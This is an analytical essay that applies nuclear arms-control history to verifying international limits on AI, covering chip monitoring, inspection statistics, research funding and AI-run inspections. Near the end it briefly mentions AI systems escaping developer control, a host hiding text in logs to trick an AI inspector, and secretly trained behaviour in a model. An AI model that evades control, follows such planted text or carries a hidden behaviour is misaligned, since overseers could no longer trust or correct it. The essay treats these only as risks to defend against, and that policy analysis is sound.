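Tefera and colleagues conclude that verified agreements need mutual trust at a time of shared vulnerability, but counts by decade cannot show this, and the INF Treaty had inspectors because neither government trusted the other. Wan and colleagues, using the same centre's data, offer a more specific explanation. START scored highest for strict checking, at 59 out of 100, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54. These agreements were between two powers of similar strength, with equal reason to demand access and equal ability to insist on it. Agreements among many states scored lower, even for equally dangerous weapons.

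### The weapons nobody negotiated over

The table includes these cases because someone argued about limiting the weapons and left a record. Weapons that governments never discussed limiting have no negotiating files, and their absence from the table can hide the effect of monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals can monitor 40 of 100 weapons. Governments open talks on 30 of those 40 and succeed with 15. Of the 60 that rivals cannot monitor, governments open talks on 5 and succeed with one.

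| | Weapons without a treaty | Of these, impossible to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that governments negotiated over | 19 | 4 (21 per cent) |
| All weapons | 84 | 59 (70 per cent) |

A historian who studied only the negotiations would blame politics for most failures and miss that poor monitoring had kept most talks from starting. Monitoring can also be blamed too often, since governments may have left a weapon off the agenda because they wanted it, without asking whether anyone could check a limit. Cyber weapons could fit either explanation. The long treaty lags are therefore good evidence that monitoring was not enough to produce a treaty, but much weaker evidence of how often a lack of monitoring prevented one.

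Seven of the ten rows also concern the United States and the Soviet Union, and the table covers only a handful of the roughly 225 arms control agreements Vaynman has counted since 1713. An article in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the American and Russian experience found that states reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. A larger sample might therefore show less dependence on a thaw like that of the late 1980s.

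The dates also reflect the American side more than the Soviet one, because American archives are far more open than Russian ones. The Soviet Union launched its first operational photographic satellite in July 1962, almost two years after the first American one returned film. Measured from the Soviet launch, the treaty lag for silos was about 10 years instead of 12, though Soviet analysts could learn a good deal about American missiles from published budgets and newspapers.

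## What the record implies for AI

The worry about AI combines three claims. AI systems may soon be able to cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one, for instance by designing a dangerous virus or escaping their developers' control. Governments will mostly refuse to hold back from building such systems unless they can check that rivals are holding back too. And the means of checking may take longer to build than the systems. If all three are true, the danger will exist for a time without any verified limit on it.

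Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the lag for verifiable AI chips in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a 2026 interview from the Center for Humane Technology. Many people at the leading AI companies expected AI to be able to design and build its own successor within 18 months. A chip company must settle a design about a year before production starts, and needs at least another year before the new chips make up most of the world's compute. Even if the design for a verifiable chip were already finished, the chips would not reach that share until about six months after such AI was expected, at the earliest.

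That gap closes if the companies are half a year too optimistic, and Fist thinks a cruder system of inspections and existing chip features might be possible within 12 months. But his figures cover only the equipment. In the fastest of the historical cases, the Soviet SS-20, it took 12 years to get from the new weapon to a treaty with working checks. The same interval after GPT-3 would end in 2032.

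### Paying for the research early

Part of the lag in monitoring underground tests was the time scientists needed for research, and funding shortened it. Several groups therefore want an AI version of Project Vela. Amodo names Vela as a model, and the Institute for Progress (2026) recommends that DARPA run a programme to build complete working prototypes. The institute ties Vela to the 1963 treaty, but Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first study of detection satellites to early 1959. The government therefore paid for the research before it had a treaty to verify, which makes Vela a better precedent for AI than the institute's account suggests.

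Much less effort has gone into verifying limits on AI. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that the world had spent less than £15 million on this and had about 15 engineers working on it full time. The Institute for Progress, counting more loosely, found barely 50 people. ARPA asked Congress for $63 million for Vela in fiscal year 1963 alone. That is more than $600 million at today's prices, or about 30 times Milton's spending estimate for AI.

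The institute would spend new money partly on shared hardware, since a single rack of the best AI servers can cost more than $3 million. It also proposes a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements, run real jobs on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Vela's engineers similarly tested a way to cheat when they muffled their own bomb in a salt cavity.

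Vela's history also supports the main objection. American monitoring was good enough for a full test ban by the late 1960s, but one is still not in force. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on rules for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, takes the test ban as proof that technical means are necessary for such agreements but not sufficient. An AI programme could likewise produce excellent instruments that no government agrees to install.

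That risk is real, but Vela narrowed the dispute. Better earthquake counts brought Washington's demand for inspections closer to Moscow's offer. The surface-wave comparison came too late to influence the 1963 talks, so an earlier start might have helped more, though the Joint Chiefs would still have opposed a full ban. The knowledge also stayed useful until the politics changed. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the 1996 treaty. Research of this kind works like insurance, and it costs little compared with what AI companies spend.

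Research can also help opponents of an agreement, as Albert Latter's work on decoupling did, so it matters who controls the research. Vela suffered because it was part of the Defense Department, which wanted to keep testing, and DARPA still belongs to that department. The Institute for Progress concedes that an American programme might make foreign governments trust the results less, but thinks speed matters more.

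Joint research would ease the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that rivals have reason to cooperate on verification tools because each gains when the others adopt them, and cites the joint American-Soviet experiment of 1988. A government can also begin alone. Around 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton suggests holding similar inspections in British data centres.

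### Limiting what governments can already check

If governments had insisted on checking everything, they would not have signed the arms agreements of 1963 and 1972. A partial limit can do some good, and it gets both sides used to monitoring. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first system covered only research reactors. It expanded to all declared plants during the 1960s and, in many countries, to undeclared ones in the 1990s. The short-notice visits that inspectors now make would have seemed an intolerable breach of sovereignty when the system began.

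Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one, as Scher and Thiergart argue in the case of AI. If three independent methods each caught 40 per cent of violations, together they would catch 78 per cent.

Daley describes a possible modest first agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size and accept monitoring of it. The agreement would prohibit only undeclared runs, so neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was about to build.

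When limits are partial, the race moves to whatever they leave out. The nuclear powers carried out well over 1,000 underground tests after the 1963 ban, and the superpowers multiplied their warheads while their launchers stayed under a cap. AI developers have similar ways around partial limits. Daley notes that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computing while it works on an answer.

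Whether the shift does harm depends on what replaces the limited activity. Moving tests underground was a clear gain because it ended most of the fallout, though weapons development continued much as before. Putting more warheads on each missile made a first strike more tempting, so the cap on launchers improved safety much less than it seemed to, although the United States had chosen those missiles before it signed. A cap on large training runs could also improve safety less than it seemed to if developers responded by spreading their work across many small, unmonitored sites. A duty to declare large runs gives them less reason to do this because it forbids little.

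The history of nuclear inspections also shows the danger of writing a partial agreement too rigidly. According to Baker, the negotiators of the original IAEA safeguards expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and thought most countries could not build a complete chain of fuel plants. When Iraq proved them wrong in 1991, the agency could start using some neglected powers at once, such as taking environmental samples. Changes that each country had to ratify took years longer, and some countries still haven't accepted them. An AI agreement with a fixed computing threshold in its text would go out of date much faster than the safeguards did.

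### Limits that have to come early

Some activities are visible only while they are happening. Outsiders could watch flight tests of missiles with several warheads, but could not count the warheads in the silos afterwards. For AI, the equivalent moments are the sale of a chip and the training of a model. Once sold, a chip can go anywhere, and once trained, a model is a file that its holder can copy. A system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but "not a warning", in Daley's words.

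Better algorithms make delay more costly. The Institute for Progress says that the efficiency of training may be rising at least tenfold a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations and leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If a developer needs 10^24 operations today to reach some dangerous ability, the figures would change like this:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
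|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | about 4 years |
| 1 | 10^23 | about 5 months |
| 2 | 10^22 | about 2 weeks |

After two years, anyone with a back room and $500,000 worth of chips could acquire the ability. Scher and colleagues judge that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI would weaken it.

It may already be too late for some limits. Fist estimates that the world has about 20 million AI chips, and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who took part in the same interview, thinks many are probably untracked. But late limits can still work. When asked in 1965 about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, Robert Oppenheimer said it was 20 years too late. Five countries had the bomb then and nine have it now, far fewer than could have built it.

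Fist estimates that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that the chips are where they should be. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 a year. If each visit checked one chip chosen at random, the chance of exposing a diversion of 4,600 chips would be

1 − (1 − 4,600 ÷ 20,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 90 per cent

At the speed assumed for H100s earlier, 4,600 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in five days. Sampling on this scale would therefore catch large-scale smuggling but could not enforce a ceiling that low. Inspectors would do better by checking whole racks, though they could never sample a chip missing from the list.

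Engineers may be able to fit monitors to equipment that companies have already bought. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches such a system for existing data centres and invites specialists to find mistakes in it. The paper is a working draft that gives the idea a definite form but does not show that it works.

Politics is a greater obstacle to early limits than hardware. Limits tend to be easiest to check when one side is far ahead, because the other has little to hide or count, but that is also when the side behind has the most reason to refuse. Moscow would not accept an American nuclear monopoly in 1946 or permanent inferiority in missiles in 1964. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect Beijing to reject any slowdown that would keep it permanently in second place. The Institute for Progress estimates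 that Chinese models are about eight months behind. A freeze at current levels would preserve that gap. A shared ceiling above both sides' current levels would let China catch up, but it would give the United States less reason to sign.

### AI as researcher, analyst and inspector

AI might shorten the lag by doing some of the research. The Institute for Progress cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. AI should help most where progress is easy to score. One such problem is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which are still far too slow for large models. A contest with more than $4 million in prizes made this kind of cryptography several times faster on average, and up to 150 times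 faster in one category.

AI cannot easily shorten the year between a chip's design and its production, and testing tamper-proof devices against skilled attackers also takes time. Egan thinks it would take well over a year to make AI monitoring equipment robust enough.

AI is already helping analysts sort data. The test-ban organisation in Vienna uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions, according to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. But they warn that the same general-purpose models could help a government hide a nuclear programme. They describe the contest with an index:

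RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is the ability to evade detection at time t and D is the ability to detect. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, is −30 and detection is ahead. They expect P to rise smoothly, because companies improve AI for commercial reasons, and D to jump only after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. Suppose, as an invented example, that P doubles every two years and D gains 15 points after a crisis in the third year. The index would go from −30 to −10 after two years and to +15 after four, so evasion would be ahead even though detection had improved. Allison and Herzog offer the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

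Detection has improved in jumps partly because of how governments chose to fund it. The Vela satellites grew out of negotiations, not a discovered violation, and a government could fund detection steadily without waiting for a crisis.

The most ambitious idea is to let an AI system do the inspecting. A human inspector who visits a data centre remembers everything, including what has nothing to do with the treaty. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes that a capable model could stand between two parties who will not show each other their data. The model must keep no memory, send information out only through controlled channels, and reliably do what the parties asked. Applied to a treaty, it might work like this:

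1. The two governments agree on a question, such as whether any job in the past month broke the limit.
2. They load the model onto a sealed computer in the host's data centre.
3. The host gives it complete logs, code and data.
4. The computer releases one word, yes or no.
5. Both sides watch while technicians wipe the machine.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a hundred of them would reveal at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters. Other privacy-preserving computing methods have the same advantage, according to Lawfare.

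The obvious difficulty is that rivals would have to trust the model. The host might hide text in its logs that tricks the model into a favourable answer, and the Institute for Progress expects an endless contest between such tricks and defences against them. Either government might also suspect the other of having trained a secret behaviour into the model. The essay *If you can't trust, then verify* says that in decades of arms control talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, although each trusted its own.

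The two sides may not need to share a model, because each government could bring its own AI inspector. Uppsala University (2026) found that in bilateral treaties with inspectors, the parties use their own people 95 per cent of the time. The host would not have to trust the visiting model with its secrets as long as only one word could leave the machine. The host could also test the model on invented logs to check that it did not report violations everywhere.

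The machine itself remains a problem, because the visitor must be sure that it ran the right model on the real data, and the host must be sure that it kept nothing. Warhead detectors raise the same problem, but the 2026 solution, which uses only parts large enough to X-ray, would not work for a chip fast enough to run a capable model.

AI systems that can tell whether a laboratory's research is forbidden may also become available only at about the same time as systems that can do that research, because judging it takes much of the same skill. Judging may turn out to be easier than doing, in which case the systems for inspection would come first.

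### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker makes the fullest case that nuclear history should encourage people who want to verify limits on AI. Baker considers a challenge manageable if a nuclear verification system faced one at least as hard, won acceptance and worked, and applies this test to secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. Baker argues that states should be able to tolerate disclosing where their data centres are, since almost all countries told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the largest data centres would cost about as much as IAEA inspections, or less. To deal with the lack of legal precedent, states could start with a limited system, as they did with nuclear verification.

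The argument depends on two preparations that Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an initial system they could strengthen quickly. Baker also reports that the strongest system in each of three groups of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but few governments have seriously tried to cheat under those systems, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record.

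Many scholars distrust the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build it, that experts disagree about its risks, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear monitors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody has a comparable way to show that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This last objection applies most strongly to rules about how AI behaves and less to Baker's proposal, which concerns chips.

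Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history gives people terms for thinking about rivalry and cautionary examples such as the failed Baruch Plan, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it gives little support to Baker's conclusion, which depends on the two cases being alike.

Of the differences, speed weakens Baker's argument most. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to approve its stronger inspection agreement. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double 20 times in six years.

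The role of private companies is less of a problem than critics suggest. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit private factories, and leading AI companies have asked for help with pacing their work. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic first try verification on each other's data centres, which would give governments tested methods to rely on.

The concentrated supply of AI chips helps verification. By Fist's figures, Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those, and large American cloud companies use about 70 per cent. A handful of companies could therefore put a new safeguard into most new chips. This advantage will shrink as China builds its own chip industry, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust safeguards that American companies control.

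AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which makes limits on them harder to enforce. Someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who stole the plans for a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. Limits on training would achieve little if companies could not keep their models from being stolen.

Deterrence also helped the world survive the nuclear lag. Once the superpowers could destroy each other, neither could expect to gain from a nuclear war, and they had time to negotiate. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after this mutual vulnerability. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because the winner of the race might gain a lasting monopoly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz summarises, hope to create a substitute by having each power threaten to disable the other's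 most dangerous AI projects.

Luck may also have helped the world avoid nuclear war in the 23 years between the first Soviet bomb and the first limits on long-range missiles. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for the whole period would have been 79 per cent, and at 3 per cent a year it would still have been about 50 per cent. Surviving one such period is therefore weak evidence that it was safe. Deterrence works only on people who can weigh a threat and have something to lose. It would not stop an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, and it might not stop a small group with a stolen model.
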